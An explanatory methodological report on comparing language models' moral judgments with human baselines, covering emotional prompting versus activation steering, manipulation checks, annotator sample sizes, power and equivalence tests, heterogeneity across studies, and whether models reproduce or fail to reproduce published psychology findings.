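Like the models, the annotators rated all three versions on the same scale, but Saim and Jiang don't report whether the annotators read the same instruction. If they didn't, that difference could account for some of the gap between people and models. If the instruction was the same, some annotators may have noticed which effect the study was testing and resisted it.

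A blind design, in which the judge sees one version per trial and no instruction about emotion, would avoid most of this. It is easy to run with models because the evaluator can start a new conversation for every version and mix in unrelated situations. The same model can then rate all three versions without comparing them, since it has no access to the other conversations.

People remember what they have read, so each person should see only one version of each act. With 99 acts, a participant could rate 33 in the original form, 33 with a positive emotion and 33 with a negative one, while other participants would rate the same acts in different versions. This design needs more people because the ratings being compared come from different individuals.

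An evaluator could also measure the demand effect by using both kinds of prompt on the same situations:

demand effect = shift with versions shown together − shift with versions shown separately

As another check, the evaluator could add an irrelevant phrase, such as "On a Tuesday", to the puppy story and ask how much the addition changes the act's acceptability. Any change in the ratings would come from the question itself.

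The shift found with separate versions is the one to compare with the smell experiment or the first experiment by Pizarro and colleagues, because nobody in those experiments saw the alternative version. It isn't necessarily more correct, since a side-by-side comparison can help a careful judge notice something relevant. Halmesvaara and colleagues switched to one scenario per person in their last experiment, partly to keep participants from guessing its purpose.

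### Is pretending to feel something like a mood?

Tak and colleagues came closer to the experiments on incidental emotion because they tried to change the model making the judgment, but their two methods differ in what the model can read about the emotion.

| Treatment | Who has the emotion | Does the text mention it? | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad smell | The judge | No | – |
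| "Feeling remorse, I did X" | The person who acted | Yes | Jack's anger |
| "Pretend to feel disgust" | A role the model plays | Yes | Asking a calm person to answer as a disgusted person would |
| Activation steering | No one in the text | No | A mood whose source goes unnoticed |

An emotional prompt is more like an instruction to act out an emotion than like a smell that induces one. A calm person asked to answer as if terrified might refuse every risk, because that is how people imagine terror. Qwen3-4B's refusal to gamble after a fear prompt looks similar. Steering had a more gradual effect. As Tak and colleagues made the steering stronger, the weight the model gave to losses relative to gains in coin-flip bets rose from about 1 to about 1.5.

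A prompt can produce an exaggerated response to a moral question. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to choose between saving one life for certain and an option that would save either three lives or five. When prompted to act afraid, the model calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose to save one, reasoning that it had been told to pretend to be afraid and "the answer should reflect that". Fear of a bad outcome can't justify this choice, because even the worst outcome of the second option would save three people.

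In the same written reasoning, the model also attributed the fear to the user at one point, writing that "the user is in a state of fear". In the corresponding example for anger, it wrote that the user had mentioned being angry and might want a more emotional response. An evaluator who means to give the model an emotion may therefore lead it to attribute that emotion to the person asking the question. The model might then change its answer to be tactful.

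Affect-as-information theory gives another reason to doubt that emotional prompts are like moods. As Tak and colleagues point out, the theory predicts that people will discount an emotion when its source is explicit, as it is in a prompt. But the models responded more strongly to prompts than to steering, which suggests that they were following an instruction.

Steering avoids the explicit instruction and allows finer control over the dose, but its effects were less reliable. At high strengths, Qwen3-4B's choices about gambles also became less sensitive to the payoffs, so a large effect of steering may partly reflect damage to the model's reasoning. Tak and colleagues found the effects of emotion most stable in structured choices such as gambles and less stable in judgments of vignettes. That is a disadvantage here because the disgust experiments used vignettes.

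### What could a manipulation check show?

A manipulation check tests whether a treatment produced the intended state. The bitter-drink replication passed one, and the Japanese replication that used written memories failed one.

Tak and colleagues used samples of the models' written reasoning as a qualitative check. Such a check is very unlikely to fail for an emotional prompt. If an evaluator tells a model to pretend to be disgusted and then asks how disgusted it is, a high rating shows only that the model followed the instruction.

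The check is more informative for steering, because no words in the prompt suggest the emotion. But a vector built from emotional texts may only make emotional words more likely. When a steered model writes "I'm shaking", the vector has changed its prose, but the verdict might have changed for some other reason.

A stronger check would examine the activations while the model is choosing its rating. The evaluator could train a classifier to detect disgust, using different texts from those used to build the vector, and then test whether it responds to disgust but not to anger or moral disapproval. Testing for moral disapproval matters because a vector that encodes it could raise condemnation even if disgust had no effect.

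The evaluator should also steer with a random vector of the same length. If this raises condemnation as much as the disgust vector does, disruption of the model is a better explanation than disgust. Simple arithmetic questions could show whether the steered model still works properly.

Asking volunteers about their disgust may draw their attention to its source or reveal the purpose of the study. With a model, an evaluator can avoid these problems by asking one copy about disgust and having another copy, with the same steering, rate the vignettes.

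Even a successful check wouldn't show that the model feels anything, or that the emotion belongs to the judge. Activations typical of angry text might represent any angry speaker. In their main steering experiments, Tak and colleagues added the vector only while the model was writing its reasoning and answer, so steering didn't affect how it first read the vignette. This makes it less likely that steering led the model to treat the character as angry, but that could still happen when the model retold the story in its reasoning. An evaluator could investigate this by testing whether "Feeling anger, I did X" activates the direction that steering adds.

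The check also can't match the strength of the two treatments. Steering worked best at strengths of 80 to 100 in Qwen3-8B and 8 to 10 in Olmo-3-7B, another small open model, and these numbers aren't comparable across models. Nobody knows which strength corresponds to the disgust from a bitter drink. An evaluator can check whether a steered model's ratings shift in the same direction as people's, and on the same vignettes. But whether the shift is larger or smaller than the human effect means little at a single arbitrary strength. A curve of ratings at every strength, up to the point where the model stops answering sensibly, would be more useful.

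## How many people, and which people, does a baseline need?

Even if people and models receive the same treatment, comparing them can fail because the evaluator asked too few people. Saim and Jiang had four annotators and published each one's mean ratings as well as the overall means, so anyone can work out how precise their human baseline is.

### Four annotators

The table below shows how much each annotator's mean rating changed when an emotion was added to the original situations. The last column is the annotator's mean for the positive versions minus their mean for the negative ones.

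| | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 | +0.57 |
| Annotator 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Annotator 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Annotator 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 | −0.77 |
| Mean | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.04 |
| 95% interval for the average person | −0.17 to +0.57 | −0.50 to +0.99 | −0.94 to +0.85 |
| 95% range for one new person | −0.62 to +1.03 | −1.41 to +1.90 | −2.05 to +1.96 |

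With negative emotion, the four shifts have a mean of 0.245 and a standard deviation s of 0.466. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s / √n = 0.245 ± 3.18 × 0.466 / √4

which runs from −0.50 to +0.99. The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the evaluator already knew how much people vary. It is 3.18 here because four people give only a rough idea of that.

Five of the seven models have mean shifts inside this interval, including GPT-5.1 (−0.24) and Llama-3.3-70B (−0.45). Qwen-3-8B (−1.15) is well outside, and Llama-3.1-8B (−0.52) is outside by 0.02. Only Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash are inside the interval for positive emotion. A model inside an interval may still differ from the average person, but four annotators are too few to show it.

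Saim and Jiang's main claim is that models rate an act higher with a positive emotion than with a negative one, and that people don't. The last column tests this most directly, because it cancels out any tendency to rate an act higher whenever the text mentions an emotion. Qwen-3-8B has a gap of 2.36 points and Llama-3.1-8B a gap of 1.44, both far above the upper limit of 0.85 for people. Llama-3.3-70B, at 0.92, is barely above that limit, and the other four models are within the range for people. So the annotators' ratings support a difference between people and two or three of the models, but not between people and language models in general.

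These intervals assume that the annotators are a random sample of the people the baseline is meant to represent, and that people's shifts roughly follow a bell curve. Saim and Jiang don't describe how they recruited the annotators, and if all four came from one university department, the interval applies to people in such departments. Four numbers are too few to check for a bell curve. One person can also change the result a lot. Without annotator 4, the mean shift with negative emotion falls from +0.25 to +0.04. The models rated all 4,678 situations, but the annotators rated only 100. The intervals don't account for the chance involved in drawing those 100, which an evaluator could mostly remove by calculating the models' shifts on the same 100.

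The last row of the table answers a different question. To predict the shift of one new person, the evaluator has to allow for how much individuals differ as well as for the uncertainty in the mean:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 0.245 ± 3.18 × 0.466 × 1.12

This range, from −1.41 to +1.90, contains all seven models. The range for positive emotion contains all of them except Qwen-3-8B.

The narrower interval is for checking whether a model responds like the average person, and the wider one is for checking whether an individual might plausibly respond as the model does. With thousands of annotators, the narrower interval would shrink almost to a point, but the wider one would stop shrinking at about two standard deviations on either side of the mean, because people would still differ from each other. A model's response can therefore be clearly different from the average person's and still be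 well within the range of ordinary people's responses.

### Why 1,200 ratings don't replace more raters

Saim and Jiang describe their human data as 1,200 ratings (100 situations, three versions, four annotators). That sounds like much more evidence than four people. But the error in the average shift has several sources, and each source shrinks with a different number:

variance of the average shift ≈ σ²(person) / p + σ²(situation) / m + σ²(residual) / (p × m)

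Here p is the number of people and m is the number of situations. The first term comes from differences between people in how they typically shift, the second from differences between situations that affect everyone, and the third from the remaining variation. Adding situations reduces the second and third terms but not the first.

If we again assume that one annotator's shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across situations, the annotator's average over 100 situations has a standard error of only about 0.15. The four annotators' averages with negative emotion have a standard deviation of 0.47, so most of the spread reflects real differences between annotators. Even with unlimited situations, the interval for four annotators would have narrowed only from ±0.74 to about ±0.70. The same number of ratings (1,200) from forty people, each rating ten of the situations, would have narrowed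 it to about ±0.21.

An analyst who mistakenly treated the 400 individual shifts as coming from 400 people would get an interval from about +0.10 to +0.39. That interval would exclude zero, as well as five of the seven models instead of two.

The usual correction for repeated ratings is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of ratings, m is the number per person, and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. Under the assumption above, ρ is only about 0.08 for the annotators' shifts, but with 100 shifts from each person, the 400 shifts are worth about 45 independent ones. In the bitter-drink replication, Ghelfi and colleagues estimated that differences between participants produced 14 percent of the variance in single ratings. Each participant gave at most six ratings, so the 5,502 ratings in that analysis are still worth more than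 3,000 independent ones. It costs far less information to ask many people a few questions than to ask a few people many.

Machine-learning researchers have often ignored this problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) criticizes earlier work on how many annotations an item needs because that work treats each item's annotations as independent of the rest, even though most annotators rate many items. The paper runs simulations on datasets that identify who gave each rating, and it recommends that dataset creators seriously consider having more annotators respond to each item.

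The number of situations in Saim and Jiang's annotation is more defensible. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator and applies it to 20 datasets. Models that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100, and the paper recommends using at least that many.

### How many people does it take to detect an effect?

The power of an experiment is its chance of producing a significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, a significance threshold of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, the number of people needed in each group is

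n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. Since d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed when samples are small. For d = 0.3, it gives 174 people per group, while Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives 176.

| Effect size d | People in each group |
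|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.11 | about 1,300 |

The last row is Landy and Goodwin's average for incidental disgust. The original bitter-drink experiment had 57 participants in three groups, or 19 per group. Solving the formula for d gives √(15.7 / 19), so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger. If the true effect were 0.11, a comparison of two such groups would be significant about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. About one in six of those significant results would point in the wrong direction.

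Ghelfi and colleagues used a related calculation to judge the original experiment. They calculated the effect size it had a one-in-three chance of detecting, which was d = 0.53 for the bitter drink against water. Their own estimate was significantly smaller. The drink could still have a small effect, but the original experiment had little chance of detecting it.

If every person rates both versions, a baseline needs only 7.85 / d_z² people, where d_z is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of people's shifts. If the annotators' standard deviation of 0.47 is typical, detecting an average shift of a quarter of a point would take about 30 people, each rating 100 situations. So Saim and Jiang could have had a reasonably informative baseline without a large survey. A blind design would lose some of this saving.

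As Lakens warns, d_z isn't interchangeable with d. The two are equal only if people's ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.5. An evaluator who compares a d_z from people with a d from a published experiment may see a difference that comes entirely from the formulas.

### When is "no significant effect" evidence of no effect?

Saim and Jiang conclude that people "do not exhibit these systematic shifts". The four annotators' mean shifts don't differ significantly from zero, but the intervals around them also include shifts as large as those of several models. With so few annotators, we would expect a non-significant result whether or not people in general respond to the narrator's emotion.

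This mistake is very common. Lakens found that 108 articles in a single journal, *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, had used the words "no effect" by August 2016. Almost all of them based that claim only on a non-significant test.

An equivalence test addresses the question properly by reversing the burden of proof. The researcher sets a margin in advance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. Only data that contradict this assumption count as evidence that the effect is negligible. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against each edge of the margin, and both must be significant.

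Lakens works through an example about moral judgment. An earlier experiment had reported that people exposed to organic food judged others more harshly (d = 0.81). In a replication, 95 people in the control group gave a mean rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and 89 people exposed to organic food gave 5.22. The pooled standard deviation was 0.894, so the standard error of the difference is

0.894 × √(1/95 + 1/89) = 0.132

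The margin was 0.384 points in either direction. The two tests are

(0.03 + 0.384) / 0.132 = 3.1

(0.03 − 0.384) / 0.132 = −2.7

With samples of this size, the first test statistic has to be above 1.65 and the second below −1.65. Both are, so the replication rules out an effect larger than 0.384 points. It doesn't show that the effect is exactly zero, which no experiment could do. Equivalently, the test succeeds if the 90 percent confidence interval, here −0.19 to +0.25, lies within the margin.

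For the four annotators, though, the same test gives a result that Lakens calls "undetermined". Their 90 percent interval for negative emotion runs from about −0.30 to +0.79. It includes zero, so it doesn't show an effect, but it also extends beyond a margin of 0.3 points, so it doesn't rule out a meaningful one. The test could rule one out only with a margin of about 0.8 points. Six of the seven models have mean shifts smaller than that with negative emotion, so an evaluator who accepted that margin would have to say that those models show no meaningful effect either.

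It takes slightly more people to show that an effect is negligible than to detect one of the same size. If the true effect is zero, the number of people needed per group for 80 percent power is 17.1 divided by the square of the margin, which is 191 for a margin of d = 0.3 and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1. Subgroups can easily be too small for this. When Ghelfi and colleagues compared the bitter drink with water, they could rule out an effect of 0.3 or larger in the whole sample but not among the 142 conservatives (p = 0.41).

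The choice of margin matters more than the arithmetic. Where theory gives no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect, which at least makes them state a number. But with human baselines, an evaluator who recruits fewer people then gets a wider margin and can more easily declare that people don't respond. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the margin in rating points, based on how large a shift would matter in the model's intended use.

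Claiming that a model is similar to people also requires an equivalence test. The five models inside the annotators' interval for negative emotion haven't passed one, so a developer would be wrong to call them human-like on this evidence.

### Would other people or another experiment give the same answer?

Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate of the effect in one experiment, but a second experiment with different people or vignettes may have a different true effect. Researchers measure this heterogeneity with τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. If τ is zero, the studies' results differ only by chance.

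*Many Labs 2* repeated 28 published findings to measure how much effects vary between places. Each was tested in about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Eleven of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain. Only one had a τ above 0.20, and eight others had values near 0.10. Most of the effects that varied were among the largest, and only one effect that was close to zero overall varied significantly. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made little difference. These results count against a common defense of effects that fail to replicate, that they are real but appear only in the right population, because an effect that was strong in some places and absent in others would vary between samples.

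Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared how much effect sizes vary between populations and between experimental designs. When researchers ran the same experiment in different populations, the median τ was 0.06. When they randomly assigned people from one population to different experiments testing the same hypothesis, it was 0.23. The second figure comes from only eleven estimates in two papers, but both papers are relevant here. One tested five hypotheses, some about moral judgment, with 12 or 13 designs for each. The other, *Competition and moral behavior*, tested one hypothesis with 45 designs. By its figures, chance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in results between those designs.

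The research on disgust fits this pattern. Ghelfi and colleagues found that the effect of the bitter drink varied little across eleven laboratories that followed one protocol. Effects varied much more across the experiments in Landy and Goodwin's collection, which used methods ranging from fart spray to films, although publication bias may have contributed to that variation.

The difference between designs limits what a large sample can achieve. The invented smell experiment with 100 people per group found d = 0.2, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.48. As an estimate of what smells do to judgments of that vignette in that room, the interval is fine. As an estimate of what incidental disgust does across the designs that somebody might reasonably have chosen, it needs to include the variation between designs:

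0.2 ± 1.96 × √(0.14² + 0.23²)

This interval runs from −0.33 to 0.73. With unlimited participants, the 0.14 would fall to zero, but the interval would still be ±0.45. Only more designs can narrow it beyond that. An evaluator with money for 2,000 people would therefore do better to divide them among several sets of vignettes and several wordings than to give everyone the same set and wording. Individual vignettes can matter a great deal, as they did in the first hypnosis experiment.

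A prediction interval expresses this variation on the scale of the effect itself. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use it to show how widely the true effect would range across similar studies. A common formula is

average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average. It has the same structure as the range for one new annotator, with studies in place of people. For incidental disgust, the confidence interval around Landy and Goodwin's average of 0.11 and the share of variation beyond sampling error imply a τ of roughly 0.22. With 50 experiments, the prediction interval is then about −0.34 to 0.56, while the confidence interval for the average is only 0.04 to 0.19. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten comparable experiments would have a true effect below zero, with disgusted people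 judging more leniently.

An evaluator who copies a single disgust experiment can't assume that people will show d = 0.11. That is the average across the whole collection, and the true effect in the copied experiment could be several times larger or have the opposite sign.

Prediction intervals can mislead when they are based on few studies. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested all the published frequentist methods in simulations. A 95 percent prediction interval covers 95 percent of the true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, many intervals cover nearly all the true effects and others cover much less, and readers can't tell from a published interval which kind it is. The range for one new annotator should be read with the same caution, since it comes from four people.

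Who the raters are may still matter, even though the differences found between populations are small. In their *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that multi-laboratory studies typically sample people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries, who may vary less than people elsewhere. *Many Labs 2* did compare more and less Western cultures and found little heterogeneity between them, but the comparison was exploratory.

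The other reason is that these studies measure how much a treatment changes people's answers. A bad smell could shift two populations' ratings by the same amount even if they disagree completely about whether eating a dead dog is wrong. A convenience sample may therefore be good enough for comparing a model's shift with a human shift. But an evaluator who compares the model's verdicts with human verdicts needs raters from the population the model is supposed to match, because that comparison depends on the level of the ratings.

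### When people disagree about the verdict

In contested situations like those in Saim and Jiang's main analysis, the mean rating can differ from every individual's rating. If half of the raters give an act 1 out of 7 and the other half give it 7, the mean is 4, the same as if everyone had given it a 4. An emotion could also push raters apart without changing the mean. Something like this may have happened with anger, which moved the annotators' ratings in different directions.

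An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing the whole distribution of ratings. For an ordered scale, one suitable measure adds up the differences between the cumulative proportions:

distance = Σ |F(human, k) − F(model, k)|, for k = 1 to 6

F(human, k) is the proportion of human ratings at or below k. The distance is the average number of scale points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If people split evenly between 1 and 7 and a model always answers 4, the difference in means is zero but the distance is 3.

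In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the distributions of human and model verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", the forum that also supplied Saim and Jiang's situations. Commenters had given 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. To make the posts harder for models to recognize, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the 7 percent that it never identified as coming from the forum. Each model then judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers measured disagreement as the absolute difference between the proportion of people and the proportion of the model's answers that called the act acceptable.

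The best single models differed from people by 0.25 on average, and a panel that combined ten models differed by 0.22. All the models were close to people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the difference rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. On these split dilemmas, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the act was acceptable.

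Some of this increase would occur even with a perfect model. If 32 human verdicts and 32 model verdicts were drawn from the same even split, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.10, compared with about 0.04 for a 95-to-5 split. The observed 0.34 is much larger, so models do differ from the commenters on contested dilemmas. But the measure also penalizes consistency. A model that always sided with the majority would score 0.05 on a dilemma where 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 where 55 percent do. The rising curve therefore shows that the models' answers vary less than people's, but doesn't by itself show that their verdicts get worse.

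People and models also gave different reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 82 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35 percent of theirs. Nine values appeared in both top tens, so the models mostly used values that people also commonly mention, but they mentioned other values much less often. A language model identified the values, and it might label the tidier prose of other models more uniformly than Reddit comments.

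Commenters on a forum aren't a random sample, and they can read each other's verdicts before posting their own, which may make them agree more than they otherwise would. Still, 32 verdicts per dilemma can reveal disagreement that four would miss. If 70 percent of people approve of an act and 30 percent don't, four random raters will be unanimous about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator will think the act is uncontroversial. With 32 raters, the margin of error is still about 17 percentage points on an even split. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 raters for each version of each vignette.

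Contested vignettes need the most raters. *AltRA-Test* uses a standard panel of three annotations per item, but it also tries panels of five, seven and ten for six datasets with low human agreement, including a collection of moral anecdotes called Scruples. Its main statistic also takes more items to stabilize where people disagree.

### What published baselines leave out

Readers can make these calculations only if evaluators publish the necessary numbers, and many don't. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks that ask models questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 percent gave a human score without saying how many people produced it. About one in five gave both the score and the number of people. One report mentioned a time limit for its human participants, and one mentioned the screen resolution.

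Test conditions can change whether models outperform people, even though a report would call either result "human performance". Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks under different conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before getting the question answered 67 percent correctly, and 13 of 20 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked answered 81 percent correctly, and six of the models beat them.

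For moral vignettes, the equivalents of viewing times are whether raters saw one version or three, what the instructions told them to consider, and how many vignettes they had already judged. Nobody appears to have audited moral benchmarks in a similar way, but AI benchmarks in general appear to be poorly documented. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to gather public documentation on 635 AI benchmarks of all kinds, and found that the median benchmark had information for 10.7 percent of the fields the system looked for. Part of that shortfall may be information the system missed.

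*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers who don't use a human baseline to explain why and to offer another point of comparison. It also cites the complaint that reports describe models as "above human average" without defining which humans. For moral judgment, the most useful addition to a report would be the individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater and a record of which vignette version each rater saw. Means and standard deviations across all ratings aren't enough, because they mix differences between people with differences between vignettes. Saim and Jiang published four rows of annotator means, which were enough to show how wide their intervals are, but many evaluators with far more raters publish only a single human average.

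## Do language models reproduce published findings that people do not?

A better human baseline would show whether a model's answers match people's, but not why. Volunteers in a disgust experiment usually haven't read about it beforehand, but a language model may have been trained on the original paper, textbooks that summarize it, and the paper that failed to replicate it. Contamination means that a model's training data includes the experiment or result that an evaluator is testing.

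Suppose a model judges Dan more harshly after a prompt that mentions disgust. It may generally condemn more when a prompt mentions disgust. It may have learned the published result about Dan. Or it may have learned from novels and forum posts that disgusted people judge harshly, and written what such a person would say. Many people could believe and write this even if disgust hardly affects their own judgments.

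Tak and colleagues suggest that their emotional prompts may work in this last way, by encouraging "folk-psychological theorizing" about how emotions should influence choices.

Models recognize some of psychology's materials. In one example from *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o identified an item as part of the Big Five Inventory, a ten-item personality questionnaire, and labeled it a measure of extraversion. A model that recognizes a test may not answer from memory, but an evaluator can't assume that it responds like someone who has never seen the test.

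### How often do models reproduce published results?

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, gave models 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals in which people had read made-up scenarios and answered questions about them. In the latest version of the paper, from June 2025, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, which are differences between conditions averaged over everyone. They reproduced 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, in which the size of a difference depends on another factor.

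*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), an earlier test on 133 published findings about the media, found a wider gap, with models reproducing 76 percent of main effects but only 27 percent of interactions. This matters for disgust because three of the four experiments by Schnall and colleagues found an effect only in body-conscious people, which is an interaction. A model could reproduce the popular summary, that disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher, without reproducing that interaction.

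These success rates compare the models with the original results, so reproducing a fluke counts as a success. If only half of the main effects were real, as Tyner and colleagues' replications of other research might suggest, a model that reproduced three-quarters of them would have reproduced many false ones, though scenario experiments may well replicate better than that. Cui and colleagues didn't repeat the experiments with people, so their success rates can't show how many of the reproduced effects are real.

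When the original study found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68 to 83 percent of cases. Some of those studies may have had too few participants to detect a real effect. But a simpler reason to expect significant results from a model is that its answers vary little within each group. Li Ning, one of the researchers, explains in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that this is because repeated calls go to the same model. Even a trivial reaction to a scenario's wording can then be statistically significant.

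The models' effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's z, a transformed correlation. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only GPT-4, the model overestimated some effects and underestimated others. GPT-4's confidence interval contained the original effect in only 19 percent of cases. The original effect fell below the interval in 52 percent and above it in 29 percent.

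Findings about ethics, race and gender were harder for models to reproduce. Li's team noticed that models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms. A model might therefore fail to reproduce a moral experiment because of its safety training, whether or not the human effect is real.

### What do models do with findings that failed in people?

A fairer test would use experiments that other researchers have already repeated with large human samples. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) ran the 14 text-only studies from *Many Labs 2* on GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B). Nine of the studies had replicated in people and five hadn't. The researchers collected 1,000 responses for each setup and varied the temperature, which controls how random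 a model's output is. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

In nine of the 15 combinations of model and temperature, the model reproduced none of the failed findings. In five it reproduced one, and GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0 reproduced three. Saynova and colleagues counted only significant effects in the direction of the original claim. Cui and colleagues counted any significant effect where the original study found none, so their much worse-looking results are not directly comparable.

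The models also produced few false positives partly because they produced few positives at all. At the lowest temperature, Llama reproduced one of the eight successful findings on which it gave usable answers. Saynova and colleagues counted a replication as failed if a model gave the same answer every time, since no effect could be calculated. A model whose answers were unaffected by any treatment would therefore have scored perfectly on the five failed findings.

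Five failed findings are too few to establish a low error rate. A model that reproduced one in three false findings would have about a 13 percent chance of reproducing none of the five. Three of the four models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and all four are now old, so the results may not apply to current models. *Many Labs 2* appeared in 2018, before any of these models existed, so their training text could have included reports that a finding had failed to replicate. Such contamination would improve their scores.

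In one experiment, GPT-4o reproduced a published finding that people contradicted. Participants chose between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. The original study reported that the kiss was more popular when participants had only a 1 percent chance of getting their choice than when they were certain to get it. In *Many Labs 2*, people showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o matched the original finding at all three temperatures tested (d = 0.16, 0.40 and 0.37). It might have learned the finding itself or a common belief about romance and long odds, but the experiment can't show which.

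Another of the failed findings came from a study reporting that people who are easily disgusted are more inclined to think that a director who encouraged gay kissing did so intentionally. *Many Labs 2* found no significant effect. Of the six combinations of model and temperature that gave an estimate, three showed a significant effect in the original direction, including GPT-4o (d = 0.46), two showed one in the opposite direction, and one showed no significant effect. The study didn't induce disgust, so we can learn little from it about the amplification hypothesis, but it shows that results for a single finding can differ between models.

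Wong and Maier's *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling* reports less encouraging pilot results for *Many Labs 2*. When given descriptions of varied people to imitate, the models agreed with the human replications on 55.6 percent of the findings that had held up in people, but on only 14.3 percent of those that had failed. Without these descriptions, the figures were 16.7 percent and zero. The percentages suggest that the pilot included only about seven failed findings. The mismatches may not all be false positives, since a model could also differ from people by showing a significant effect in the reverse direction.

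### How does a model get an effect size of 21.6?

Saynova and colleagues measured their largest effect in an experiment about a company vice president whose decision has a side effect. People are more likely to call the side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with d = 21.6. No effect in *Many Labs 2*, including those from the original studies, was larger than 2.

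On a seven-point scale, two means can differ by at most six points, so a d of 21.6 would require a standard deviation below 0.28. The d is this large mostly because GPT-4o's answers varied so little. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were larger than 4. When every answer is the same, the standard deviation is zero and d can't be calculated. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) had already run into this problem with GPT-3.5 in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*.

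*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports moral ratings that show how misleading d can be. People and GPT-4o-mini rated how ethical it is to set traps to kill either rats or stray cats, on a scale from −4 to +4. The table gives mean ratings, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Who rated | Stray cats | Rats | Shift in points | d |
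|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2.78 (1.80) | +1.24 (2.07) | 4.02 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.96 (0.06) | −1.59 (0.36) | 2.37 | 9.2 |

Replacing cats with rats changed people's ratings by more points than the model's, yet the model's d is over four times as large. d divides each shift by a standard deviation, which for people reflects how much they disagree with each other and for the model reflects how much its answers vary over ten runs. Dividing the model's shift by the human standard deviation gives 1.2, which correctly places the model's effect below the human one. An evaluator can report that figure alongside the raw points.

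Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In an experiment on whether calling people "consumers" reduces trust, Llama's effect size fell from 0.78 to 0.30, 0.11 and 0.01 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.5. An evaluator could get very different effect sizes by choosing the temperature, and no fact about people determines which temperature is right. Personas are a more natural source of variation, and in Wong and Maier's pilot they made the variance of the models' answers 2.4 times as large.

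Some newer models show effects about as large as those in people. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models descriptions of 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system. After accounting for political affiliation, the label explained about 0.3 percent of the variance in people's ratings and 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's. In Llama 3.2 3B, it explained 16.8 percent. Models therefore don't always inflate effects, although this is one experiment and it doesn't concern moral judgment.

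### What happens when the prompt names the experiment?

An evaluator can look for contamination by changing the cues that could help a model recognize an experiment. Bose (2026) tested every combination of two such changes in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. The prompt either named the psychological experiment or presented it as a routine task. The content was either the textbook version or an invented version with the same structure, which the model was unlikely to have seen.

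One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's test of conformity. A participant has to say which of three lines matches a fourth, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted participants wrote the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replied. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

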